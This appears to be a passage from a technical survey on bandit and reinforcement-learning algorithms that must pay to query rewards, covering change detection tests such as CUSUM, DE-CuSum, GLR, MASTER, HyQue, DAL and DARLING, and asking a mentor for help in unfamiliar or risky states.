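Sometimes the designer has a fixed number of queries instead of a price for each. A team of assessors may have time for 2,000 judgements, for example. Li and Li designed an algorithm for this case called HyQue, which doesn't need to know how much the rewards will move. It builds on MASTER, an algorithm for agents with free feedback from *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021). With a budget of $Q = 2{,}000$ queries for 10,000 rounds, HyQue works as follows:

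1. It divides the run into blocks of 10, 20, 40, 80 rounds and so on. The first block has $b = 2T/Q$ rounds, and each later block is twice as long as the one before.
2. Within a block, it runs several copies of UCB1 on different time scales. One copy covers the whole block. Shorter copies start at random: a copy that lasts half the block has a 71% chance of starting at each of its two possible starting points, and one that lasts a quarter has a 50% chance at each of four. Where copies overlap, the shortest one chooses the actions.
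3. Each copy queries in the first tenth of the rounds it controls (in general, a fraction $1/b$), and at least once. For the rest of its time it picks actions at random in the same proportions, without querying. If it took an action in 20 of 50 query rounds, it now takes that action 40% of the time.
4. These guaranteed queries use only about half the budget. If the agent falls too far behind an even pace, it makes extra queries. By round 5,000 an even pace would be 1,000 queries. HyQue allows a shortfall of about 224 at that point, so it tops up if it has made 776 or fewer.
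5. After each query, it tests whether recent rewards are much higher or lower than its estimates imply. If so, it discards what it has learned and starts again with the smallest block, although *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) finds that MASTER's own tests cannot fire over a wide range of run lengths.

The short copies prevent long gaps between queries. In a block of 2,560 rounds, the longest copy would query in at most the first 256 rounds and in none of the other 2,304. But a new copy starts about every 50 rounds on average, and each one begins with a query. Even if no test fires, each new copy learns from fresh rewards. When that copy ends, though, control returns to a longer copy with older estimates.

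Repeating actions in the same proportions makes the loss predictable. If rewards stay the same, the average loss in a round without a query equals the average loss in the query rounds. However, the agent keeps taking some inferior actions without learning from them.

### Error regret and drift regret

Li and Li divide the loss in rounds without a query into two parts. Error regret comes from estimates that are imprecise because the agent made too few queries. Drift regret comes from estimates that are out of date because rewards have changed since the last query. With a fixed budget, reducing one tends to increase the other.

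The conflict is easiest to see in a simpler algorithm that Li and Li provide for a known variation budget $V_T$. It divides the run into batches of equal length $L$, queries at the start of each and uses the results for the rest of the batch. Each batch gets $QL/T$ queries. The error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, while a change can go unnoticed for up to $L$ rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

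$$\text{error regret} \sim T\sqrt{\frac{KT}{QL}}, \qquad \text{drift regret} \sim V_T L$$

Longer batches reduce the first and increase the second. The two are equal when $L$ is about $K^{1/3}T/(Q^{1/3}V_T^{2/3})$, and the total regret is then of the same order as Li and Li's lower bound:

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,V_T^{1/3}\,T}{Q^{1/3}}$$

HyQue achieves the same order, apart from logarithmic factors, without knowing $V_T$.

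With two actions, $V_T = 1$ and 2,000 queries over 10,000 rounds, the simpler algorithm uses batches of about 885 rounds and queries in the first 177 rounds of each. With 250 queries, an eighth as many, the batches are twice as long and each has 44 queries instead of 177. The estimates are half as precise and stay in use for twice as long, so both kinds of regret double, as does the bound.

When rewards are fixed, regret is of order $T\sqrt{K/Q}$, so halving it takes four times as many queries, rather than the eight times needed when rewards change. Relative to free feedback, a budget of $Q$ queries multiplies the regret by $\sqrt{T/Q}$ under fixed rewards and by $(T/Q)^{1/3}$ under changing ones. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) also finds the square-root factor, for a program that chooses between language models and can evaluate only some of their answers.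 The factor is smaller for changing rewards, but it multiplies a regret that is already higher with free feedback.

These bounds describe how the loss grows but are a poor guide to its size. In the example with 2,000 queries, the upper bound for the simpler algorithm is about 8,500, while the most any agent could lose is 10,000. The lower bound is about 10. Li and Li report no experiments that would show where the actual loss lies between these bounds.

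HyQue's guarantee also requires the query budget to grow faster than $T^{3/4}$, which is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds and about 32,000 for a million. The variation budget must lie between $1/K$ and $\sqrt{Q}/K$, or 0.5 and about 22 in the example. The step of the proof that limits how long the agent can go without a query uses a simplified model of the chances that copies start, not the actual chances. This makes the guarantee less secure than the lower bound, which doesn't depend on that step. The simpler algorithm avoids both the step and the $T^{3/4}$ condition, but it has to be given $V_T$.

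### Why the budget shouldn't go first

Schur and colleagues proved that when rewards are fixed, an agent loses nothing by making all its queries at the start. An agent that does this when rewards can change becomes a query-stopping agent as soon as its budget runs out.

Suppose a run lasts 10,000 rounds, and a coin flip every 1,000 rounds decides which of two actions succeeds 70% of the time and which 30%. The agent knows when the flips happen but has only 200 queries. If it uses them all in the first 1,000 rounds, it has to guess in the other nine periods and is wrong half the time, so it loses about 1,800 successes compared with always choosing the better action. If it makes 20 queries at the start of each period, it picks the better action about 97% of the time and loses about 170 in total.

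Spreading the queries works because the first few help the most. A single query raises the agent's chance of picking the better action from 50% to 70%, while the next 19 together add only about 27 percentage points. Li and Li's lower bound also implies diminishing returns, since what an agent can gain in a period grows at most with the square root of the number of queries it makes in that period. Moving queries from a period that has many to one that has few raises the limit on the agent's total gain.

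Spreading queries evenly can't make up for too small a budget. If the coin flip happened every 50 rounds, the same 200 queries would allow only one per period. The agent would then lose about 1,200, still less than the roughly 1,900 it would lose by making 20 queries in each of the first ten periods and guessing afterwards.

A designer who pays per query can use the same bound to decide how large the budget should be. If the query cost is $c$ and the regret is $D/Q^{1/3}$, where $D$ grows in proportion to $T$, the total $cQ + D/Q^{1/3}$ is lowest when

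$$Q = \left(\frac{D}{3c}\right)^{3/4}$$

This rough calculation, which Li and Li don't make, implies that the number of queries should grow like $T^{3/4}$, so a run 16 times as long needs eight times as many. Query fees then make up a quarter of the total loss. But HyQue's guarantee requires a budget that grows faster than $T^{3/4}$, so it doesn't quite cover the budget that a designer who pays for queries would choose.

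## Detecting a change and starting to query again

A single probe is weak evidence of a change. In the running example, action A succeeds with probability 0.7 until round 2,000 and 0.3 after it, while action B succeeds half the time throughout. A fails fairly often even before its fall, so the agent has to combine the results of many probes before it gives up on A. A complete procedure for re-querying has six steps:

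1. The agent probes the incumbent now and then, and the challengers too.
2. After each paid reward, it updates a running test for a change in that action's average.
3. While the test points towards a change, it queries more often.
4. If the test passes a threshold, it raises an alarm.
5. It then makes a burst of queries to find out what has changed and which action is now best.
6. It commits to that action and goes back to occasional probes.

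The detection delay is the time from a change to the alarm. An agent that has to query to see rewards must measure this delay in both queries and rounds, because the number of queries determines the total query cost and the number of rounds determines how long the agent keeps taking the wrong action. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, which are alarms raised when nothing has changed.

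### The cumulative-sum test

The standard running test is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. It keeps a score $W$, which starts at 0 and changes after each paid reward $R_n$:

$$W_n = \max\left\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(R_n)}{p_0(R_n)}\right\}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of that reward before the change and $p_1$ its probability afterwards. A failure of A is 7/3 times as likely after the fall as before it, so each failure adds $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$ to the score, and each success subtracts the same amount. The score never drops below 0, so later failures don't first have to cancel out a long run of earlier successes, as they do for an agent that averages all its data.

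After the fall, A fails 70% of the time, so each query adds about 0.34 to the score on average. With a threshold of $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$, the agent therefore needs about 20 queries to raise the alarm. Before the fall, the score tends to drop by 0.34 per query, so it stays close to 0. The exact averages for three thresholds are:

| Threshold | Queries from the fall to the alarm | Queries between false alarms |
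|---|---|---|
| $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ | 13 | 690 |
| $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ | 21 | 8,900 |
| $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ | 26 | 49,000 |

A higher threshold adds only a few queries to the delay but makes false alarms far rarer. A threshold of $\ln 1{,}000$, about 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 queries between false alarms. Here the average is higher because the score moves in steps of 0.85, so the first value it can reach above 6.9 is 7.6.

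The delay is a bigger problem when measured in rounds. If the agent queries A once every 100 rounds, 20 queries take about 2,000 rounds. The agent loses about 400 in reward during that time, a quarter of what it would lose by never querying again. The chance of a false alarm in a run of 10,000 rounds is about 1%.

How much the agent should trust an alarm also depends on how often rewards change. At one query per 100 rounds, false alarms come about once every 890,000 rounds. Only about 1% of alarms are false if A falls once per 10,000 rounds on average, but more than half are false if it falls once per million rounds.

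### Querying more often on suspicion

Nearly all of those 2,000 rounds pass between queries, even when several failures in a row already point to a change. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, use the score itself to decide when to take the next observation. Their algorithm, DE-CuSum, lets the score go below 0. With $t$ now counting rounds and $\ell_{t+1}$ standing for the log-likelihood ratio of the new reward, the rule is

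$$W_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \max\{W_t + \ell_{t+1},\, -F\} & \text{if } W_t \ge 0 \quad \text{(query)}\\ \min\{W_t + s,\, 0\} & \text{if } W_t < 0 \quad \text{(skip)} \end{cases}$$

When a reward takes the score below 0, the agent stops querying, and the score rises by a small step $s$ per round until it returns to 0. The break is longer when there is stronger evidence that nothing has changed, but the score's floor of $-F$ limits its length. According to *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014), the agent never skips more than $F/s + 1$ observations in a row, and its false-alarm rate is no worse than that of CUSUM with the same threshold.

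In the running example, with $s = 0.0034$ and a floor low enough not to matter, a success when the score is 0 leads to a break of 250 rounds. A failure raises the score to 0.85, and the agent queries again in the next round. As long as A stays at 0.7, the agent queries in about 1% of rounds, the same as an agent that queries every 100 rounds.

After A falls, the current break lasts another 125 rounds on average. Lucky successes then cause further breaks totaling about 190 rounds, and the queries take 21 rounds. The alarm comes after about 330 rounds instead of 2,000, and the agent loses about 67 in reward instead of 400. False alarms are still 8,900 queries apart on average.

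A designer who can estimate the hazard rate $h$ can use an earlier algorithm by Banerjee and Veeravalli, DE-Shiryaev, which tracks the probability $p$ that the change has already happened. In each round the agent first allows for a new change, and if it queries, it also updates on the reward:

$$\tilde p = p + (1-p)h, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{\tilde p\,L}{\tilde p\,L + 1 - \tilde p}$$

where $L$ is the likelihood ratio $p_1(R)/p_0(R)$. If the agent skips the query, $p_{\text{new}}$ is just $\tilde p$. It queries only while $p$ is above a lower threshold, and raises the alarm when $p$ passes an upper one. The earlier example of an agent that queried at a 3.2% chance of a fall already had such a lower threshold. After a success its belief drops to 1.4%, and with $h$ = 1/10,000 it takes about 185 rounds to climb back.

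For reasonable limits, the designer can set the two thresholds separately. The upper one depends on how many false alarms are acceptable and the lower one on the query budget. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm and $D$ the average evidence per reward, the delay approaches

$$\frac{|\ln\alpha|}{D + |\ln(1-h)|}$$

as $\alpha$ becomes very small. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $D = 0.34$, this is again about 20. It leaves out the evidence the agent needs to get from a 3.2% belief to even odds, which takes another 10 queries.

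*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that for normally distributed data and a moderate false-alarm probability, DE-Shiryaev's detection delay stays within 10% of the delay with full sampling, even when it takes less than half as many observations. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that DE-Shiryaev also does substantially better than a scheme that fixes in advance which observations to skip.

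With 99% fewer queries, however, DE-CuSum would take 330 rounds to detect A's fall, compared with 21 for an agent that queried in every round. Banerjee and Veeravalli note that the fewer observations the agent may take, the smaller $\alpha$ has to be before their delay formula becomes accurate. Their algorithms also monitor only one stream of data and require the designer to specify both the pre-change and post-change reward distributions.

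### When the new average is unknown

The generalised likelihood-ratio test (GLR) doesn't require either distribution in advance. It takes all $n$ rewards of an action so far, splits them at every possible point $k$, and measures how much better two separate averages fit the data than a single one:

$$G_n = \max_{k<n}\left[k\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:k},\hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-k)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{k+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})\right]$$

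$$\mathrm{kl}(x,y) = x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

The three averages $\hat\mu$ are of the rewards before the split, the rewards after it, and all the rewards. In its experiments, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* uses the alarm threshold $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta)$ with $\delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$ for a run of $T$ rounds.

Suppose the agent starts with 100 early results for A, 70 of them successes, and A then succeeds only 30% of the time. After 60 more queries, $G_n$ passes the threshold of about 12.2. This is three times as many as CUSUM needs, partly because the test has to estimate both averages and partly because its threshold limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. At one query per 100 rounds, the alarm would come after 6,000 rounds and a loss of 1,200.

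When queries count against the agent's return, it's therefore worth using whatever the designer knows about the change, even if that is only a rough estimate of the new average. A CUSUM set up for a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 tends to rise whenever A's true average is below 0.5, which is also when B becomes the better action. If A falls to 0.4, the alarm takes about 35 queries. If A falls only to 0.6, where it is still the best action, a needless alarm takes more than 500 queries on average. A GLR test is designed to detect any change in the average, whether or not B becomes the better action.

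### Thresholds that are out of reach

MASTER, the algorithm from *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, detects changes less directly. Like HyQue, it runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm on several time scales. It restarts when the rewards violate the guarantees that the algorithm would have if nothing changed. One test checks whether a copy's average reward is much higher than the algorithm's lowest estimate of the best available reward. The other checks whether the rewards are much lower than those estimates. The threshold for the second test is

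$$18\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln(T/\delta)\,\rho(t), \qquad \rho(t) \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}$$

and for the first it is three times as high. Here $\delta$ is an error probability below 1 and $t$ is the number of rounds tested. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the two thresholds are at least 71 and 23. But rewards and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so neither difference can ever exceed 1.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli prove this observation formally in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* They conclude that MASTER's tests can trigger only in runs of at least 1.24 billion rounds, or 143 billion for a bandit with two actions. MASTER's upper bound on regret is larger than the length of the run, and therefore uninformative, until the run exceeds about 400 trillion rounds.

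The figure of 1.24 billion is somewhat too strict, because it comes from the first test and either test can raise an alarm. For the second test alone, the same inequality gives about 80 million rounds in general and about 9 billion for two actions. This correction is an inference from the published formulas, and it makes no difference to a run of 10,000 or a million rounds.

Simulations with five actions agree with the theorem. In 4,000 runs of 100,000 rounds per setting, MASTER never declared a change. Its regret was similar to that of an algorithm that restarted at random in 5% of rounds. GLRklUCB, which combines a bandit algorithm with a GLR test, declared 8.3 changes on average when there were ten evenly spaced changes of moderate size. Methods with such tests had the lowest regret in nearly every setting, and often beat an algorithm that was given the frequency of changes.

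The most successful versions had no forced probes. That result doesn't transfer to an agent that is penalized for each query, because the underlying bandit algorithms keep trying other actions for a while and observe every reward without a penalty.

HyQue, the algorithm for a fixed query budget, uses two tests of the same form on its queried rewards. Li and Li don't examine whether those tests can fire, but their formulas suggest that HyQue has the same problem. With two actions and 2,000 queries in 10,000 rounds, the lower threshold is about 150, even if a single copy makes all the queries. The difference compared with that threshold is at most 1 if HyQue caps its estimates at 1, as MASTER requires, and below about 6 if it doesn't. At one query per five rounds, the test could fire only after about 26 billion rounds. If this inference is right, HyQue never raises an alarm in a run of practical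 length, and it adapts only because it keeps starting short copies with fresh queries and begins again with each new block.

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) report a second problem with MASTER, an error in the proof of its regret bound. MASTER starts its copies at random, and one step of the proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of those starts but still uses the original probabilities. They know of no way to repair the step, so the bound is left without a proof. Li and Li analyse HyQue's query rounds in much the same way, so their upper bound may have the same gap, though this too is an inference. Their lower bound doesn't depend on MASTER.

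### Detection-augmented learning and DARLING

Two later methods replace MASTER's indirect tests with direct ones. The modular design by Huang and colleagues combines a bandit algorithm, a change detector and forced probes. Detection-augmented learning (DAL) extends this design to many other kinds of bandit problem. The agent takes every monitored action once after each restart and again at long intervals. It runs a GLR or similar test on each action's probe results. If any test raises an alarm, the agent resets the bandit algorithm and clears all the histories.

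The regret guarantee in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* has two main conditions. Each change must noticeably shift the average reward of at least one monitored action, and changes must be far enough apart for the detector to collect data before and after each one. With $K$ actions, $M$ changes and a suitable bandit algorithm, regret over $T$ rounds is then of order $\sqrt{K(M+1)T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the agent doesn't know $M$.

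The schedule behind this guarantee is very sparse, however. Before the first restart, the agent goes through the monitored actions once every

$$2\sqrt{KT}\,(\ln T)^2$$

rounds. For two actions and a run of 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 24,000 rounds, so the run ends before the second set of probes. In a run of a billion rounds there would be only about 26 sets, still too few for a GLR test to detect A's fall. The guarantee describes what happens as runs become extremely long, which is the same objection that its authors raise against MASTER.

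In most of the experiments, DAL avoids this difficulty by also testing the rewards from the bandit algorithm's own choices. In runs of 50,000 rounds across nine kinds of bandit problem, it generally had lower regret than its competitors, including some that were given information about the changes. Its advantage was largest when rewards stayed constant for long periods. On nine real data sets, including click logs, share prices and records of COVID-19 treatments, it ranked first or close to first. But an agent that is penalised for asking to see rewards would not have most of these extra rewards to test.

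The comparison of probing rules described earlier is a better guide for such an agent, because the detectors in that comparison used only probe results. In runs of a million rounds, the average delay in detecting a change, not counting missed changes, was 7,482 rounds when the agent probed the actions in turn and 3,288 when it chose probes based on the evidence so far.

DARLING applies the same idea to problems with several states, in which the agent plays many short episodes. In occasional probing episodes, the agent chooses actions at random and uses the results only to look for changes. One set of tests checks for changes in the rewards, and another checks for changes in which state follows each action. After an alarm, the agent again restarts everything at the end of the episode. If an agent can always see states but must query to see rewards, the second set of tests requires no queries,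 although the random actions can still lose reward.

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that any algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{SKH^3MT}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $K$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps per episode, $M$ the number of changes and $T$ the number of episodes. DARLING matches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, if changes are far enough apart and random actions reach every state often enough. MASTER's tests would need more than $10^{19}$ episodes to trigger in the same problems. In experiments with 50,000 episodes, DARLING collected more reward than the other methods in every setting with abrupt changes, although nearly all of these settings violated its assumptions.

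Neither of these regret bounds covers an agent that pays for its rewards. The table shows what each method uses.

| Method | Rewards it uses | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Any that the agent queries | The designer specifies the averages before and after the change |
| DE-CuSum, DE-Shiryaev | Those it chooses to query | As for CUSUM, and each test monitors one action |
| HyQue | A fixed budget of queries | Its alarms probably can't fire in practice |
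| MASTER | Every reward | Its alarms can't fire in practice, and its proof has an error |
| DAL | Every reward | Changes must be noticeable and far apart |
| DARLING | Every reward and every next state | As for DAL, and random actions must reach every state |

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm about A doesn't mean that B is now the better action. The alarm may be false, or B may have fallen as well, for instance because a stricter assessor has taken over. Suppose the agent switches to B in round 2,330, when DE-CuSum typically raises the alarm. If B has also dropped by 0.4, to 0.1, the agent loses 0.2 in every remaining round, or about 1,530 in total.

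DAL and DARLING guard against this by discarding all earlier data. In the running example, a full restart would repeat the 200 initial queries and cost about 220. GLRklUCB can instead restart only the action whose history triggered the alarm. This costs much less, but the agent still relies on old data about B.

A short burst of queries is a reasonable compromise. The agent repeats the earlier 20-query check of A and takes fewer than ten successes as confirmation that A has fallen. It also queries B 20 times and takes at least six successes as a sign that B is still near 0.5. B fails this check 2% of the time if it hasn't changed, and passes 1% of the time if it has dropped to 0.1. The whole burst costs about 44, a fifth as much as a full restart. If the burst misses a real fall in A, the change-detection test starts again from 0 and usually raises another alarm within a few hundred rounds.

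In total, the procedure loses about 230 after the initial 200 rounds: 18 for probes before the fall, 88 during the detection delay, 44 for the burst and about 76 for probes of the new incumbent. This excludes occasional mistakes and any probes of the rejected action, but adding them would still leave the total well below the 1,600 lost by an agent that never asks again.

The alternative to an alarm is to forget old data continuously, for example with a sliding window that keeps only recent results. Discounting keeps all of them but gives a result from round $s$ the weight $\gamma^{t-s}$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

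$$\hat\mu_t = \frac{\sum_s \gamma^{t-s} R_s}{\sum_s \gamma^{t-s}}$$

where both sums run over the rounds in which the agent queried.

Forgetting works much less well when the agent sees few rewards. At one query per 100 rounds, a window of 1,000 rounds contains ten results. Even if A stays at 0.7, there is a 5% chance at any given time that fewer than half of them are successes, which makes A look worse than B. With a window of 5,000 rounds, which contains 50 results, this happens only about 0.1% of the time. But after A falls, the average takes about 2,500 rounds to drop to 0.5, and the agent loses 500 in reward. If the agent saw every reward without having to query, the shorter window would contain 1,000 rewards and the problem would hardly arise.

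Discounting alone also doesn't make an agent that has stopped querying start again. Without new results, the numerator and denominator of the estimate for A shrink at the same rate, so the estimate stays at 0.7. But the total weight of the data does shrink, and a designer can base a query rule on it. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the weight of 100 results falls to 10 after about 2,300 rounds. If the agent queries A whenever the weight is below 10, it resumes then and queries about once every 100 rounds afterward.

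The better approach depends on how rewards change. A detector lets the agent keep all its data through a long period without changes, whereas a window discards good data. When rewards drift continuously, there may be no such period. In DAL's experiments on drift, the discounting algorithm WeightUCB had 3.4 and 7.3 times DAL's regret at the slowest drift in two of the three settings. At faster rates, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three. WeightUCB was also given the total amount of drift in each run, which was an advantage.

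### Changes that detectors miss

The number of samples needed to detect a shift grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so halving the shift quadruples the number. If A falls only to 0.48, each reward provides about 0.10 units of evidence instead of 0.34, even for a CUSUM set up for exactly that fall. The alarm then takes about 66 queries, or about 6,600 rounds at one query per 100 rounds. The delay hardly matters here because B is better by only 0.02.

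However, a smaller shift doesn't always mean a smaller loss from missing it. If a third action averages 0.69, an agent that misses a fall in A's average from 0.7 to 0.6 loses 0.09 per round. Each reward provides only about 0.02 units of evidence of that fall, so detecting it takes about 300 queries.

The simulations in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* include a setting of this kind, in which the worst action becomes the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05. With ten such changes in 100,000 rounds, GLRklUCB declared only 1.2 changes on average, compared with 8.3 when the changes were moderate. It also missed most changes when they were frequent, declaring fewer than 100 when there were 3,163 moderate changes, or about one every 32 rounds.

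An agent can miss a large change that happens gradually. Suppose A declines steadily from 0.7 to 0.3 over 8,000 rounds, and the agent queries it every 100 rounds. If the agent compares the latest 20 results with the 20 before them, the true averages differ by only 0.1, while chance alone typically produces differences of about 0.14. No single comparison stands out, even though A ends up far below B.

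CUSUM does better because it compares each result with the original average of 0.7. But its score doesn't tend to rise until A drops below 0.5, halfway through the decline, and then rises slowly at first. Without chance fluctuations, the score would reach the threshold about 4,000 rounds later, when A has fallen almost to 0.3 and the agent has lost about 400. The guarantees for DAL and DARLING don't cover drift.

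An improvement in B doesn't affect A's rewards, so each rejected action needs its own test as well as its own probes. More tests produce more false alarms. With ten actions, the designer can keep the overall false-alarm rate roughly constant by raising each threshold by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, which adds about seven queries to the delay in detecting a change like A's.

Known relationships between actions can reduce the number of probes. Suppose each of 100 actions has ten measurable features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. Any change in the weights then shifts the average reward of at least one of ten suitably chosen actions, so DAL has to monitor only those ten. When the agent sees only a total for a set of items, a rise in one item's value can cancel a fall in another's. For example, if an assessor gives one score to each set of three recommendations, the agent could probe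 sets that cover every item and still miss the change. It therefore has to choose sets whose totals can't all stay the same when item values change.

In problems with several states, an agent may also be unable to reach the states where rewards have changed. DARLING's experiments used "combination locks", in which the agent reaches some states only after a particular sequence of actions. If a lock has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and only one sequence is correct, an agent acting at random reaches the end in about one of every 1,000 probing episodes. A test that needs just 20 rewards from the last state would then take about 20,000 probing episodes.

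## Asking again in unfamiliar states

The people who give rewards may keep the same standards while the agent moves into states it has never asked about. For example, customers of the software company may start asking about a new product. This is easier to handle than a change of standards, because the agent can see that a state is new without asking for a reward.

The basic rule is that the agent queries when the current state is further than a threshold $\varepsilon$ from every state it has already queried. Suppose the program describes each customer by years of experience, from 0 to 10, and sets the threshold at one year. Suppose also, for simplicity, that one query shows which of the two replies is better for that customer.

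| Customer's experience | Nearest queried customer | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 years | None yet | Queries |
| 2.6 years | 0.6 years away | Reuses the answer for 2.0 |
| 4.1 years | 2.1 years away | Queries |
| 3.3 years | 0.8 years away | Reuses the answer for 4.1 |
| 9.0 years | 4.9 years away | Queries |

The program never queries two customers within a year of each other, so it can make at most ten queries, however long it runs, but it may be slightly wrong about everyone else. If reusing an answer from a customer one year away loses up to 0.1 each time, the total loss could reach about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. This possible loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

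A threshold of 0.1 years allows up to 100 queries and limits the loss to about 100. If each query counts as a loss of 1, no other threshold gives a lower combined limit. For a run 100 times as long, a million rounds, the best threshold is 0.01 years, and the limits on queries and loss rise only tenfold, to 1,000 each. A threshold that shrinks as runs get longer therefore avoids linear regret. An agent that sees only the reward of its own reply would need to try and query both replies in each region, and to repeat the queries if scores are noisy.

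### Asking a mentor

Trying both replies is harmless in customer support, but a self-driving car can't safely learn which actions cause crashes by trying them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. The agent has no information about which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without outside help.

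The agent gets help from a mentor, such as a surgeon who supervises a surgical robot. Before it acts, the agent can query the mentor to learn what action the mentor would take in the current state. The agent never sees a reward. Its regret is the total reward the mentor would have collected from the same starting state minus the agent's own total, so the mentor doesn't have to be perfect. Queries don't reduce the agent's reward, but the aim is to keep both their number and the regret low.

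An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), points out that permission to ask isn't enough, because the agent also needs a way to decide when. Plaut and colleagues base that decision on an assumption they call local generalisation. Let $\mu(s, a)$ be the probability of avoiding an irreversible error when taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. For any two states $s$ and $s'$,

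$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

The assumption is that when an agent copies what the mentor did in a similar state, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two states. A doctor who knows how to treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can probably treat a 3.1 mm spot the same way. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails unless the agent represents the two cases as far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it has to measure distances correctly.

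In each round the algorithm works as follows:

1. A default algorithm, which learns to predict the mentor's choices, proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is more than $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and records it.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. In a small random share of these rounds it asks the mentor anyway, so that the default algorithm keeps learning.

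This is stricter than the rule in the customer example, because the program needs a record of the mentor taking the same action in a nearby state. If the mentor sent step-by-step instructions to the customer with 4.1 years of experience and the program is about to send a short answer to one with 3.3, it has to ask, unless it has a record of the mentor sending a short answer to a similar customer.

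For $n$ features and $T$ rounds, Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the number of queries are both at most of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from logarithms and some constants. Both therefore grow more slowly than the run. The proof requires that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity.

With one feature and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is 0.01 and the agent makes about 1,000 random queries. The default algorithm still makes about ten mistakes, multiplied by a factor that depends on how complex the mentor's policy is. But the agent follows the algorithm's proposals only in familiar states, where each mistake adds at most $0.01L$ to the risk of an irreversible error. The added risk over the whole run is about $0.1L$ times the same factor, and it shrinks as runs get longer. An irreversible error can reduce reward in every later round, so the regret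 is up to 10,000 times this risk, which is on the order of $T^{3/4}$.

Most of those queries are random rather than triggered by the distance rule. If the states span one unit, a threshold of 0.01 leaves room for only about 100 recorded states per action, compared with 1,000 random queries.

The guarantee becomes very weak with more features. Halving the bound on the average number of queries per round requires a run 16 times as long with one feature, but about four million times as long with ten. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" in such cases, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

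### Why a fixed mentor avoids linear regret

This result is compatible with the finding of Liang and colleagues that an assistant without feedback makes mistakes in proportion to the length of the run. In their proof, the correct action in the same situation switches at an unknown time. Plaut and colleagues fix the mentor's policy before the run starts, so an answer never goes out of date. The agent's knowledge can fall short only when it meets a new state, which it can recognize without asking the mentor.

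The guarantee fails if the mentor changes strategy, as experts who guide robots sometimes do. In familiar states the distance rule would never trigger, so the agent would make only random queries. One version of the algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, and divides the weight by $e$ each time the mentor's answer to one of these queries contradicts the policy. Suppose the mentor reverses its view of some kind of question after round 2,000. The old policy has been right about those questions until then, so the new one needs roughly 2,000 more rounds to catch up. If the reversal comes halfway through a run, catching up takes the rest of it. The loss is then linear again even though the agent is still asking, for the same reason that UCB1 took so long to return to its earlier choice.

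### Inputs that move between hidden domains

An agent can also react to new states without a sharp threshold. QuFUR, the uncertainty-based algorithm of Chen and colleagues, queries less and less often as a kind of input becomes familiar. They designed it for inputs that come from several domains, or topics, when nobody tells the program which domain an input belongs to or when the domain changes.

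In the earlier example with a single repeated input, the chance of a query had dropped to about 0.7% after 10,000 rounds. If an unrelated input then appears, the program has no data on it, so the chance of a query goes back to 100%. It drops again as answers accumulate, and the program makes about 13 queries in the first 100 rounds with the new input. When the first input returns, the chance is 0.7% again, because the program still has the old answers.

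The bounds depend on how long each domain lasts and how complex it is. Let domain $u$ last $T_u$ rounds in total, and let its inputs vary in $d_u$ independent directions. After $q$ queries the uncertainty is roughly $d_u/q$. The chance of a query is $\alpha$ times this uncertainty, so the number of queries grows like $\sqrt{\alpha d_u T_u}$. The expected loss per round is at most about as large as the uncertainty, which makes the total loss about $1/\alpha$ times the number of queries. Leaving out logarithms and the noise level,

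$$\text{queries} \sim \sum_u \sqrt{\alpha\, d_u T_u}, \qquad \text{regret} \sim \sum_u \sqrt{\frac{d_u T_u}{\alpha}}$$

With a budget of $B$ queries, the regret is then of order $\left(\sum_u \sqrt{d_u T_u}\right)^2 / B$. By the same reasoning, a program that queries at a constant rate has regret of order $\left(\sum_u d_u\right) T / B$ if the domains have nothing in common.

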